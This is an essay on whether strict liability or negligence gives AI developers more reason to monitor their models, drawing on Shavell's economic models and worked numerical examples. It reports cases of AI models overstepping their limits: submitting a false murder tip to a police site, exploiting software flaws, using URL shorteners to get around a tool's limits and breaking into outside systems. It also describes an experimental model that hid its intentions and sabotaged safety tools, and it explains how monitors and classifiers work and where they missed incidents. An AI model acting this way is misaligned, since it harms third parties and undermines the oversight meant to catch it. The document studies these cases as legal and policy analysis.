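# Strict Liability or Negligence: Which Gives AI Developers More Reason to Monitor Their Models?

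## What developers can monitor, and the two kinds of liability

AI liability law determines who pays when an AI system harms someone. In the United States and other common-law countries, most of it comes from tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury. Courts applying these rules have two main standards to choose from. Under strict liability, the party that caused the harm pays for it, however careful it was. Under negligence, that party pays only if it took less care than the law required. Lawyers usually compare the two by how well they compensate victims and deter carelessness, but the choice also affects how much reason developers have to find out what their own models do, which they do not always know.

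On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The form indicated that the sender might have information about one of the murders listed there. Anthropic had set the model to think up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and the tip was one result. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), which carried the Associated Press account. They then found the submission in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

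Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the false tip, since it ended up in a spam folder and nobody would recover much in court over it.

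According to Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, the company that had built the model and set it the task discovered what the model had done two months after the event. By this account, the police heard a few weeks after that. If the tip had named an innocent person and reached a detective, the whole delay would have mattered.

### What monitoring consists of

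For liability purposes, monitoring covers a developer's efforts to find out how its model behaves by testing it before release, watching it in use, and investigating whatever turns up.

Testing before release is the most familiar part of monitoring. Developers run a model through prepared scenarios and publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports assessments of the model's safeguards, its conduct when working on its own as an agent, its broad alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend), its tendency to find shortcuts to complete tests, and its possible misuse in producing dangerous weapons. One test of harmful conduct by agents uses scenarios in which earlier Claude models had resorted to blackmail. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* gives Anthropic's result, which is that Haiku 4.5 and every Claude model since have scored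 full marks, meaning that none of them blackmails anyone in the test. But that test covered only blackmail, and nine months after the system card appeared, Haiku 4.5 wrote to the Philadelphia police with an invented murder tip.

Developers can next monitor a model during internal use, which has become more important as companies let models act on company computers before releasing them to customers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes two methods. One is a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect as they happen. When a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The other method uses automated monitors to review transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, for escapes and badly configured test environments.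 The monitors found several faulty configurations that models had made use of, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

Reading transcripts is difficult because there are so many of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real third-party systems during hacking tests. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and staff noticed the gap in August only because they were assembling files to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481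 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

A developer can evidently look through hundreds of millions of records when it wants to, but what it finds depends on where it looks and what it has decided to count. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic began its review in July with cybersecurity tests, then widened it to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It searched first for incidents as severe as the ones it already knew about, and turned to lesser cases, the kind covered in the October report, only after finding none. The review was still going on when the report came out.

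After release, a developer is monitoring how other people use its model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can scan traffic for signs of trouble, within the limits of its privacy promises to customers. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run a copy and the developer can't see how it is used. Either way, some information has to come from users or from strangers the model has affected. Rijo reports that even in the October cases, which arose in testing and internal use, the operator of one URL shortening service contacted Anthropic.

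Monitoring takes staff and computing time, but acting on what it finds can be much more expensive. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after the hacking incidents Anthropic paused some training and moved whole teams to other work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before it could go back. Both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some releases. After the October findings, Anthropic also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools caught such behaviour reliably. Until then, it could not run tests that need the live web to grade Claude on real-world tasks. Delays are expensive in an industry that competes on speed, and a developer deciding how closely to monitor will have some idea of what a discovery might oblige it to do.

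All this matters more because developers can't tell from a language model's design what it will do. Engineers can more or less predict how most manufactured products, such as brakes, will behave from their designs. A language model, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, is a very large mathematical function that its developer has fitted to much of the text on the internet and then trained further. The developer learns what the function does largely by running it. Some of what it does is emergent harmful behaviour, meaning harmful conduct that the developer neither designed nor specifically expected.

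In an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers trained an experimental model on real coding environments used in developing Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. This laboratory result is evidence that such behaviour can arise, but gives little indication of how often it does in products on the market. A developer that tests only for known hazards will tend to miss behaviour like this.

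### Tort law and its two standards

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a powerful general-purpose model. Some months later, a user tells the model to make money, and it tries to do so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the company intended or predicted. To make the developer pay under ordinary negligence law, an account holder would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damages, the four elements listed in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025).

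Duty is the obligation to take reasonable care. Everyone owes it, even without a contract, to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, so a stranger who has never used the model can sue. The general duty protects people's bodies and property, but the law protects other interests, such as reputation and peace of mind, more narrowly. Purely financial losses are also harder to recover, which may be a problem for the account holder. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

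Breach means falling short of due care, the level of precaution the court requires. Judges and juries determine that level from precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry custom. If a developer skipped a safety test that all its competitors run, the plaintiff would have strong evidence of breach.

To prove causation, the account holder must link the developer's breach, whether an act or an omission, to the model's behaviour, and that behaviour to the missing money. This can be hard because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a person whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. Courts also generally refuse recovery for unforeseeable injuries, and nobody yet knows how they will apply that limit to a model that does something its makers never thought of. Much depends on how broadly a court frames the question. Perhaps no one foresaw this particular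 theft, but many people foresaw that an agent told to make money might break the law to do so.

Damages are the money a liable defendant owes the victim. Compensatory damages are meant to make up the victim's loss. Punitive damages go beyond that loss to punish the defendant or deter others, and American courts generally reserve them for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness.

Under negligence, a driver who runs over a pedestrian while drunk, speeding or reading a text message has breached the duty of care and must pay. If a sober, attentive driver keeping to the speed limit hits someone who steps out from behind a parked van, the driver has not breached that duty, and the pedestrian bears the loss. Negligence can be called conduct-based liability because the court's decision depends on how the driver behaved, even if the injury is the same in both cases.

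The rule for blasting is different. A contractor who uses explosives to clear rock near a row of houses must pay for cracked walls even if the charges were the right size, the crew was properly trained and everyone on the street was warned. The homeowner still has to prove that the blast caused the damage, and what the damage was, but does not have to prove breach. This is strict liability, or outcome-based liability. In its purest form, according to Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle*, it excludes victims who caused the injury themselves or knowingly accepted the risk.

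Negligence is the default standard for most activities, including driving. American courts reserve strict liability for a few categories, including "abnormally dangerous" activities such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is in the community. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could conceivably qualify. They add that courts are reluctant to expand the category and typically do not hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their possession.

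Product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods, mixes strict liability and negligence in proportions that vary from state to state. It remains unsettled whether a language model is a "product" under this law.

Courts have so far rarely applied these rules to general-purpose models. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the companies that make them. Ramakrishnan writes that by 2026 state and federal courts had begun to consider the first major group of lawsuits, and legislatures had begun to pass statutes, mostly to address harms such as chatbot-induced suicides.

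### Looking, fixing and telling

When people say that liability will make developers "take safety seriously", they may mean several activities. Looking means trying to find out what a model does, including things nobody expected. Fixing means changing the model, or the conditions under which it runs, to make a harm less likely. Telling means reporting the findings to the people affected, the authorities or the public.

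Anthropic did some monitoring, fixing and reporting in October. It reviewed transcripts, altered its training, cut off live internet access in evaluations, notified the agencies concerned, briefed the White House and published a report. These three activities don't always go together. A company can find a problem and leave it alone because fixing it would delay a release, or it can find and fix a problem without telling anyone. It can even act without monitoring, since a blanket measure like cutting off the internet protects websites from behaviour that no one has identified yet. Targeted remedies depend on identifying the behaviour first. Anthropic's alignment researchers say of their own case studies that once someone can point to an agent altering records or hiding a code change, developers and evaluators can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

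Disclosure can also be partial. The October report withholds the names of the affected organisations for respectable reasons, partly because they asked and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As Rijo notes, it also gives no count of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders cannot work out how often Claude does such things. Once a developer publishes an account of a failure, lawyers for anyone injured by that failure can use it. A liability rule that gives a developer good reason to fix its model could therefore give it little reason to disclose what was wrong, or conceivably even to look for problems.

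Developers have to notice harmful emergent behaviour, which nobody designed or expected, before they can design a specific remedy for it or warn anyone about it. The main dispute over whether strict liability or negligence gives them more reason to look for it is between two legal scholars. Gabriel Weil favours strict liability for frontier AI and would make liability the main means of governing it. Ramakrishnan defends a form of negligence that courts would strengthen for the purpose, combined with regulation under which government bodies or independent experts make sure that developers investigate their models' risks.

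## How careful, and how much: Shavell's model of care and activity

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree partly about how an economic model of accidents applies to AI. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained the model with drivers and pedestrians. A driver can make accidents rarer by driving more carefully or by driving less. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) showed that both rules can lead drivers to take the right amount of care, but that under negligence they will still drive too much.

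Shavell's model assumes that the injurer knows the risk, cares only about the money it can expect to gain or lose, and can always pay damages. It also assumes that courts make no mistakes and cost nothing to use. None of these assumptions fully holds for real developers and courts, but economists start with them to isolate the effect of each liability rule.

### Care

Suppose a developer puts its model to a particular use, such as answering a bank's customers, and call each such use a deployment. The developer spends x on care, which includes anything that makes an accident less likely, from filters to people reading logs. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but by less with each additional dollar. If an accident does harm h, the expected harm is p(x)h, and the total cost of the deployment to society is x + p(x)h. The level of care that minimizes this total is x₀. Up to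 x₀, an extra dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by more than a dollar, and beyond x₀ it reduces it by less.

Under strict liability the developer pays x for precautions and h whenever an accident happens. Its expected cost, x + p(x)h, equals the cost to society, so it chooses x₀.

Under negligence the result is the same for a different reason. Suppose the court sets due care at x₀. A developer that takes x₀ spends x₀ on care and owes no damages, so spending more would be a waste. If it takes less care, it is liable and its total cost is again x + p(x)h, which is at least x₀ + p(x₀)h and therefore more than x₀. So the developer takes x₀.

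According to Shavell's survey of the field, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the economist John Prather Brown first proved this in 1973. Shavell adds that under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also work out x₀ and find out what the developer did.

In a hypothetical example, an accident does $100m of harm and the developer has three options for each deployment.

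| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m |
| Standard | $2.5m | 3% | $3m | $5.5m |
| Heavy | $5m | 2% | $2m | $7m |

Standard safeguards are best. Heavy ones cost another $2.5m and prevent only another $1m of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays the amount in the last column, so it picks standard safeguards. Under negligence, a court that has made the same calculation will require standard safeguards. The developer then expects to pay $10m without them, $2.5m with them or $5m with heavy ones, so it makes the same choice. The remaining $3m of expected harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

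### Activity

That $3m matters once the developer can choose how many deployments to make. Let z be the number of deployments and b(z) the developer's total benefit from them, with each new deployment adding less than the one before. The socially best choice of x and z maximizes b(z) − z(x + p(x)h). However many deployments there are, the cost of each, x + p(x)h, should be as low as possible, so the right level of care is still x₀. The developer should then add deployments until the benefit from one more, b′(z), equals its cost, x₀ + p(x₀)h.

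A strictly liable developer pays both parts of that cost, so it makes the socially optimal number of deployments. A developer under negligence takes due care and owes no damages, so it counts only x₀ for each deployment and continues until b′(z) = x₀. Since b′(z) falls as deployments increase, this leads to too many deployments. The size of the excess depends on p(x₀)h, the expected harm that remains despite due care.

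In the example, suppose the best deployment is worth $10m to the developer, the next $9m, and so on down in steps of $1m. Under strict liability each deployment costs the developer $5.5m, so it makes the five worth $6m or more. Under negligence each costs it $2.5m, so it makes eight. The three additional deployments are worth $12m in total but cost society $16.5m, a net loss of $4.5m. Expected harm rises from $15m under strict liability to $24m under negligence, where the victims bear all of it.

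Activity level matters especially for emergent harmful behaviour, because a developer that cannot yet design a specific safeguard can still release the model to fewer customers or let it do fewer things.

### Precautions a court cannot see

Shavell also notes that a court can only require precautions it can observe, and this point bears more directly on monitoring. If care has a visible part v and a hidden part u, the probability of an accident is p(v, u). Under strict liability the developer minimises v + u + p(v, u)h and chooses the right amount of both, because it pays for an accident whatever the court observed. Under negligence the court can set a standard only for v. A developer that meets this standard escapes liability, so it has no financial reason to spend anything on u.

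Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. He extends the point to precautions that a court can see but cannot judge, because the right level is hard to calculate. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the case of a construction firm with an old crane. A court can see the crane, but the firm may keep it, guessing that a plaintiff would struggle to prove a clear need for a new one. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for any crane accident, so it might well replace the crane.

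The depth of a developer's monitoring seems hard for a court to judge, as in the mirror and crane examples. A court can easily establish that a developer ran the usual tests, published a system card and installed a classifier. It will find it much harder to say how patiently staff should have read transcripts, how sensitive the filter for suspicious ones should have been, or whether an odd result deserved another week of work. For example, Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents missed a batch of transcripts. A court could tell that the search took place, but even an expert witness might hesitate to say whether a reasonable company would have spotted the gap sooner.

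Suppose the developer in the example could spend another $0.5m per deployment to have people read transcripts closely, cutting expected harm from $3m to $2.2m. That saves $0.8m, so it is worth doing. A strictly liable developer does it and is $0.3m better off on each deployment. A developer under negligence skips it on all eight deployments because its standard safeguards already protect it from liability, so it would gain nothing from the extra reading.

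This argument has limits. Monitoring an AI model leaves far better records than a driver's glance in a mirror, and plaintiffs' lawyers can demand to see them, though the records may not prove negligence. Companies may also monitor closely to protect their reputations or improve their products. The argument suggests that strict liability gives developers more reason to monitor, but nobody has measured how much more. Still, the extra monitoring would be the kind most likely to find something unexpected, since the tests everyone runs look mainly for known problems.

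### Strangers and customers

The victims in the argument so far, such as pedestrians or the Philadelphia police, have had no dealings with the developer. Shavell also considers sellers whose products injure their own customers, where the price can provide some of the incentives that the law otherwise would.

Suppose that competition pushes the price of a deployment down to what it costs the developer, and that a deployment can harm only the customer who bought it. Under negligence the price is $2.5m, and the customer also bears $3m of expected harm. Customers who know this treat the full price as $5.5m, and five of them buy, which is the right number. If they think the expected harm is only $1m, the full price looks like $3.5m and seven buy. If they overestimate it at $5m, only three do. Under strict liability the developer pays for the harm, so the price is $5.5m and five customers buy whatever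 they believe about the risk. This holds only for harm that money can compensate. Shavell notes that someone who underestimates the risk of dying from a product will still take too much risk, since compensation is no use to them.

Shavell also considers sellers who face no liability. If customers know how risky each seller is, they will avoid the dangerous ones, so sellers will take care to keep their customers. But if customers know only the average risk across the industry, no seller has a reason to be careful. For example, diners who cannot tell which restaurants have clean kitchens will not pay more to eat at those restaurants.

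AI customers are probably much like these diners. Most know that language models sometimes go wrong, but few could say which developer's model is more likely to go wrong in a way nobody has yet seen. The developer may not know either. Weil argues that liability matters most for third parties because, unlike customers, they can't put pressure on a developer by taking their business elsewhere. He is surely right about third parties. He adds that market pressure from customers is imperfect when harms are hard to detect, and for emergent behaviour there could be very little of it.

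### Whether releasing an unpredictable model is care or activity

Shavell's result depends on courts leaving activity levels out of the negligence standard. He thinks they mostly do, perhaps because they would have trouble working out the right level. Weil bases his argument about AI on this. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that a negligence court examines precautions at the margin and cannot fault a defendant for undertaking a dangerous activity carefully. Some failures of AI models come from emergent behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In such cases, Weil writes, "negligence doctrine has no purchase", because the court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

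Weil's earlier essay illustrates the argument with an SUV driver who runs someone over. The court considers how carefully the driver drove, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling one.

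Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong both conceptually and legally. Releasing a model that might behave dangerously can be described as too much activity or as too little care, and he finds the second description more natural. Even if release counts as activity, courts have sometimes held that doing a thing at all was negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where they cannot do so without substantial risk to others.

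Ramakrishnan accepts that no judge would let a jury punish a truck driver for taking the scenic route. He argues that society tolerates that sort of risk from drivers but does not similarly tolerate companies releasing AI systems they cannot predict. Juries also never hear about the economists' distinction between care and activity. California's standard instructions ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that told jurors its model's conduct was impossible to foresee would be inviting punitive damages.

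He has looked for a case in which a developer tried this defence against a claim of dangerously misaligned behaviour, and found none. Defendants instead say that they took reasonable precautions. When the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI over its chatbot's part in his death, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health. This is only modest evidence, because chatbots' effects on distressed users were a recognised danger and OpenAI had tests to point to. A harm that no one had thought to test for would be a harder case for Ramakrishnan, and courts have hardly begun to see such cases.

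He seems to have the stronger legal argument, since a negligence court can condemn a release. But Shavell's problem remains, as the example shows. Suppose a jury asks whether the developer's eight deployments, taken together, were reasonable. They are worth $52m and cost society $44m, so the jury would say yes. Yet the last three are wasteful, and to discover that, the jury would have to know what each deployment was worth and what harm it threatened. *Lance v. Wyeth* concerned a drug that nobody should take, and deciding that is much easier than deciding how many people should take a fairly good drug. Negligence can probably stop a developer from releasing a model that does more harm than good, but it is far less suited to making the developer deploy a useful but unpredictable model slightly less.

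On Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence gives companies more reason to monitor their models than Weil allows. If a jury can ask why a company released a model whose behaviour it could not predict, the company will want to show that it examined the model carefully, and it will favour the kinds of monitoring it can show to a jury.

### Benefits the developer does not collect

In Shavell's model, the only benefits are the developer's own gains. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability concerns the benefits this leaves out. Many useful activities benefit people who pay nothing for them, so under strict liability, whoever carries on such an activity pays for all of its harm but collects only part of its benefit. He thinks this problem is particularly serious for general-purpose models, whose benefits can spread as widely as those of computers or the internet.

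The result changes if every deployment also brings $3m of benefit to outsiders, perhaps because a medical chatbot catches infections before patients pass them on. That benefit cancels the $3m of expected harm, so all eight deployments are worth making, and the developer under negligence makes them. The strictly liable developer still stops at five, so society loses $4.5m, the same amount as before, but now from too few deployments instead of too many.

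Shavell and Weil both give the usual reply, which is to keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits separately. The arithmetic supports them, since a subsidy of $3m per deployment cuts the strictly liable developer's cost to $2.5m and it makes all eight. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could estimate the benefits of so general a technology. His more interesting objection is that a subsidy per deployment doesn't correct what the model does within each one. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse too often, and a subsidy for the whole deployment won't change that. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would, and no legislature will write the thousands of separate subsidies this approach would need.

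This argument is strong for information that people can misuse but much weaker for emergent harmful behaviour, as Ramakrishnan more or less grants. Nobody loses a benefit when a model stops stealing money or urging a user to commit suicide. He says that carefully drawn strict liability for such clear malfunctions would largely avoid his objection, but argues that a negligence rule could achieve the same result by making breach easier to prove.

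Others would limit strict liability to the most dangerous systems. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI-risk advocacy group, would apply it to developers of the most powerful systems when these cause catastrophic harm. Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, proposes extending the rule for blasting to advanced models in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. He wrote after OpenAI's models had broken into several outside services during testing. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for one of these breaches, at the AI platform Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the rule to physical injury and property damage, and that applying it to stolen data would be a stretch.

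Ramakrishnan objects that lines of this kind are hard to draw. If the ability to run a cyberattack unaided is abnormally dangerous, a court would still have to decide whether the ability to find weaknesses in complicated code, or in simple code, is too. To decide, it would have to weigh risks and benefits, as courts already do in negligence cases.

American courts also generally refuse to treat an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is common. Weil argues that frontier AI is uncommon because so few organisations have the computing power to train such models, so the remaining question is how much risk is left after reasonable care. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous capabilities will soon be widespread. Shavell would abolish the requirement that an activity be uncommon, because it shields common activities from strict liability even though harm increases with the number of people doing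 them. He found no other country with such a restriction, and traces it to the advisers who drafted an influential American summary of tort law in 1938.

### When the deployer can reduce the risk too

A developer is often one of two parties that could have prevented an accident. The other is the deployer, the business or professional that puts the model to work. Shavell's model also covers accidents that either side can prevent, but its second party is the victim rather than a deployer. Careful pedestrians have no reason to walk less if drivers pay for accidents, and careful drivers have no reason to drive less if pedestrians bear their own losses. For both sides to behave correctly, each would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible when one side receives whatever the other pays. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can therefore get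 both sides to behave correctly. They would do so if drivers paid the state and victims got nothing, but few legislators would defend that rule.

Developers and deployers can at least bargain over price, and some recent papers formally model the results. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) considers one company that supplies a model to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of any accident, and the supplier gains from safety only through the fees it can negotiate for a safer model. Both the supplier and the firms can spend money on safety. The supplier may spend too little, because its work benefits every firm and the fees return only part of that value to it. The firms spend more than is best for their industry as a whole, because each hopes to get ahead of its rivals. When the supplier does more, the firms cut back, but never enough to reduce total safety.

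Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum for safety does not reduce anyone's spending on it. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, with one supplier and one firm, in which weak regulation can backfire. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. His main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the results are of little help in judging how much safety the public should want.

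*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) deals with liability directly. An expert, such as a doctor, must choose between a safe course and a risky one that may harm a patient. The expert can ask an AI system, which sometimes hallucinates, giving a plausible but unfounded answer. The expert can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations. The developer can spend money, on better data or more testing for instance, to make hallucinations rarer, but the expert cannot see how much it has spent.

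If the expert is liable, the expert checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer does not invest in improving the technology, because it cannot charge for improvements that customers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the expert usually checks too little, knowing that someone else will pay. A doctor who cares a great deal about reputation may instead avoid using the AI at all, expecting to be tempted into carelessness.

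How much a liable developer invests in accuracy depends on whether it expects the expert to check the AI's answers. Let q be the chance that the risky course would do harm H, and a the chance that the AI's answer is sound. An unsound answer is random, so it favours the risky course half the time. The developer's expected damages are then q(1 − a)H/2, and each percentage point of accuracy saves it qH/200. In one illustration, De Chiara and colleagues set H at 20 and q at 30 per cent, which makes the saving 0.03. If the expert also checks and catches 80 per cent of hallucinations, the saving drops to 0.006. A vigilant deployer therefore gives the developer less reason to improve its product, and better tools for checking can leave the AI less accurate than it should be.

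The better rule depends on how reliable the AI is. Making the expert liable can be best while the AI is good enough to use but still needs checking. Once it is reliable enough for experts to stop checking, liability should move to the developer, who is then the only one able to reduce the risk. De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer pays if the expert checked and the expert pays otherwise. This narrows the case for always holding the expert liable, but it leads experts to check too much, and it works only if a court can verify that they checked.

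A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design divides responsibility in a somewhat similar way. If an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, the developer is liable unless the user or a company that modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

The doctor in this model reads a recommendation and then decides what to do. The deployer of an agent that sends emails or fills in forms by itself has much less chance to check its work, which seems to strengthen the case for developer liability well before such agents become reliable. That case also depends heavily on the developer keeping the system's accuracy secret. When De Chiara and colleagues let the expert see how accurate the system is, leaving the expert liable produces the right amount of both checking and investment, because the developer can charge for every improvement. They think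 secrecy is the more realistic assumption, since developers seldom disclose their training data or system designs.

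## Whether it pays to find out: liability and information about risk

The drivers in Shavell's 1980 model already know how dangerous their driving is, but an AI developer often has to spend money to learn whether its model is dangerous, and it may decide not to. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) studies how liability rules affect that decision. *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell 1992) studies the similar decision to pay a lawyer for advice about what one might later owe. Both papers conclude that strict liability gives people the right incentive to find out. Under negligence, the incentive may be too weak or too strong, depending on how courts treat a defendant who did not know.

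The value of information is the gain from learning something before making a decision. Its private value is the developer's gain, and its social value is the gain to everyone, including possible victims. Most of the problems with negligence arise because the two can differ.

### A model that may be dangerous

Suppose a developer has trained a model that has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Without a fix, a dangerous model will cause $100m of harm, while a safe one will cause none. The developer can spend $30m on a fix that cuts a dangerous model's chance of causing the harm to 10 per cent. It doesn't know whether its model is dangerous, but it can find out by spending $4m on monitoring.

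If the developer releases the model without monitoring or fixing it, the expected cost to society is 20 per cent of $100m, or $20m. If the developer fixes the model without monitoring it, society spends $30m and still expects $2m of harm, a total of $32m. If the developer monitors the model and fixes it only if it is dangerous, society spends $4m on monitoring and has a 20 per cent chance of paying for a $30m fix and bearing a further $10m of expected harm. The expected total is $12m, which is $8m less than releasing the model without monitoring or fixing it.

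A strictly liable developer pays for monitoring, fixes and harm, so its costs are the same as society's. It monitors because its total cost is $12m with monitoring and $20m without. Its costs would match society's whatever the numbers, so under strict liability information is worth the same to the developer as to society. If monitoring cost $13m, the total with monitoring would be $21m, and the developer would rightly choose not to monitor.

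### Four ways to judge a developer that did not know

A court applying negligence has to decide how much care a developer owed if it never found out its model was dangerous. Shavell considered several possible answers. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) define four in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. The paper's names for these are easy to confuse, so this section uses plainer ones, with the originals in brackets.

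Under the actual-knowledge rule ("actual information" negligence), the court requires whatever care made sense given what the developer knew. A developer that did not monitor knew only that its model had a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Fixing the model without monitoring would have cost society $32m, compared with $20m for doing nothing, so due care was to do nothing, and the developer owes nothing when the harm occurs. Had it monitored, it would have paid $4m and had a 20 per cent chance of having to spend $30m on the fix to avoid liability, for an average total of $10m. The developer therefore chooses not to monitor, and the victims bear the whole $20m.

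Under the duty-to-investigate rule ("complete" negligence), a developer that doesn't find out whether its model is dangerous is in breach, however much care it took in other ways. It is therefore liable for any harm and expects to pay $20m. A developer that monitors its model, and fixes it if it is dangerous, owes no damages and expects to pay $10m. So the developer monitors, leaving victims with $2m of expected harm.

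Under the full-information rule ("unconditional" negligence), the court sets due care as if every developer knew whether its model was dangerous. Ignorance is not itself a breach, but a developer that releases a dangerous model unfixed breaches its duty even if it did not know of the danger. The developer again expects to pay $20m if it stays ignorant and $10m if it monitors. Courts do something similar in real cases. Ben-Shahar, in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, notes that they often judge a product's design using information that came from years of use and that science could not have supplied when the product was made. The asbestos litigation is the best-known example.

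Under the conditional rule, the court decides whether monitoring was worth its cost. If it was, the standard is the same as under the full-information rule. If it wasn't, the developer need only take the care that makes sense for someone who hasn't monitored. Monitoring is worth its cost at $4m, so the developer compares $20m with $10m and monitors.

According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, Shavell found that the actual-knowledge rule gives too little reason to get information and the full-information rule gives too much. The conditional rule and the duty to investigate both lead to the right amount, but the duty does so only if courts impose it where monitoring is worthwhile. Because Kaplow and Shavell used the full-information rule, they found that companies buy too much advice under negligence. They also found that, under both kinds of liability, companies buy too much advice about mistakes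 courts are likely to make, since such advice makes nobody safer.

American law has no single rule for ignorance of a risk, but courts have often come close to imposing a duty to investigate. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing responsibility for what AI systems do, cites decisions that treated sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, and one that held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. It compares an AI developer with a tugboat operator who had failed to obtain the means of learning about a danger. According to the paper, the developer's position is arguably weaker because the developer already has signs of risk and ignores them. That reasoning applies only to a developer whose records contain such signs, and one that never ran the relevant test looks more like the tugboat operator.

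A developer that runs no tests may be treated as worse than negligent. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which proposes ways to measure what a company knows when software does part of its thinking, argues that deploying a high-stakes AI system without any validation would be evidence of recklessness, the unjustified disregard of a risk. So a developer that hoped to benefit from an actual-knowledge rule would do better to run the usual tests and not investigate odd results than to run no tests at all.

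### Changing one number

Changing one number at a time shows that the actual-knowledge rule does not always discourage monitoring and that a duty to investigate does not always improve matters. Each cell in this table gives the developer's expected cost if it stays ignorant, then its expected cost if it monitors.

| Rule | Original numbers | Fix costs $10m | Monitoring costs $13m |
|---|---|---|---|
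| Strict liability | $20m / $12m | $12m / $8m | $20m / $21m |
| Duty to investigate | $20m / $10m | $12m / $6m | $20m / $19m |
| Full information | $20m / $10m | $10m / $6m | $20m / $19m |
| Conditional | $20m / $10m | $10m / $6m | $0 / $13m |
| Actual knowledge | $0 / $10m | $10m / $6m | $0 / $19m |

The row for strict liability also shows the cost to society, so a rule works well when the cheaper option in each column is the same as under strict liability.

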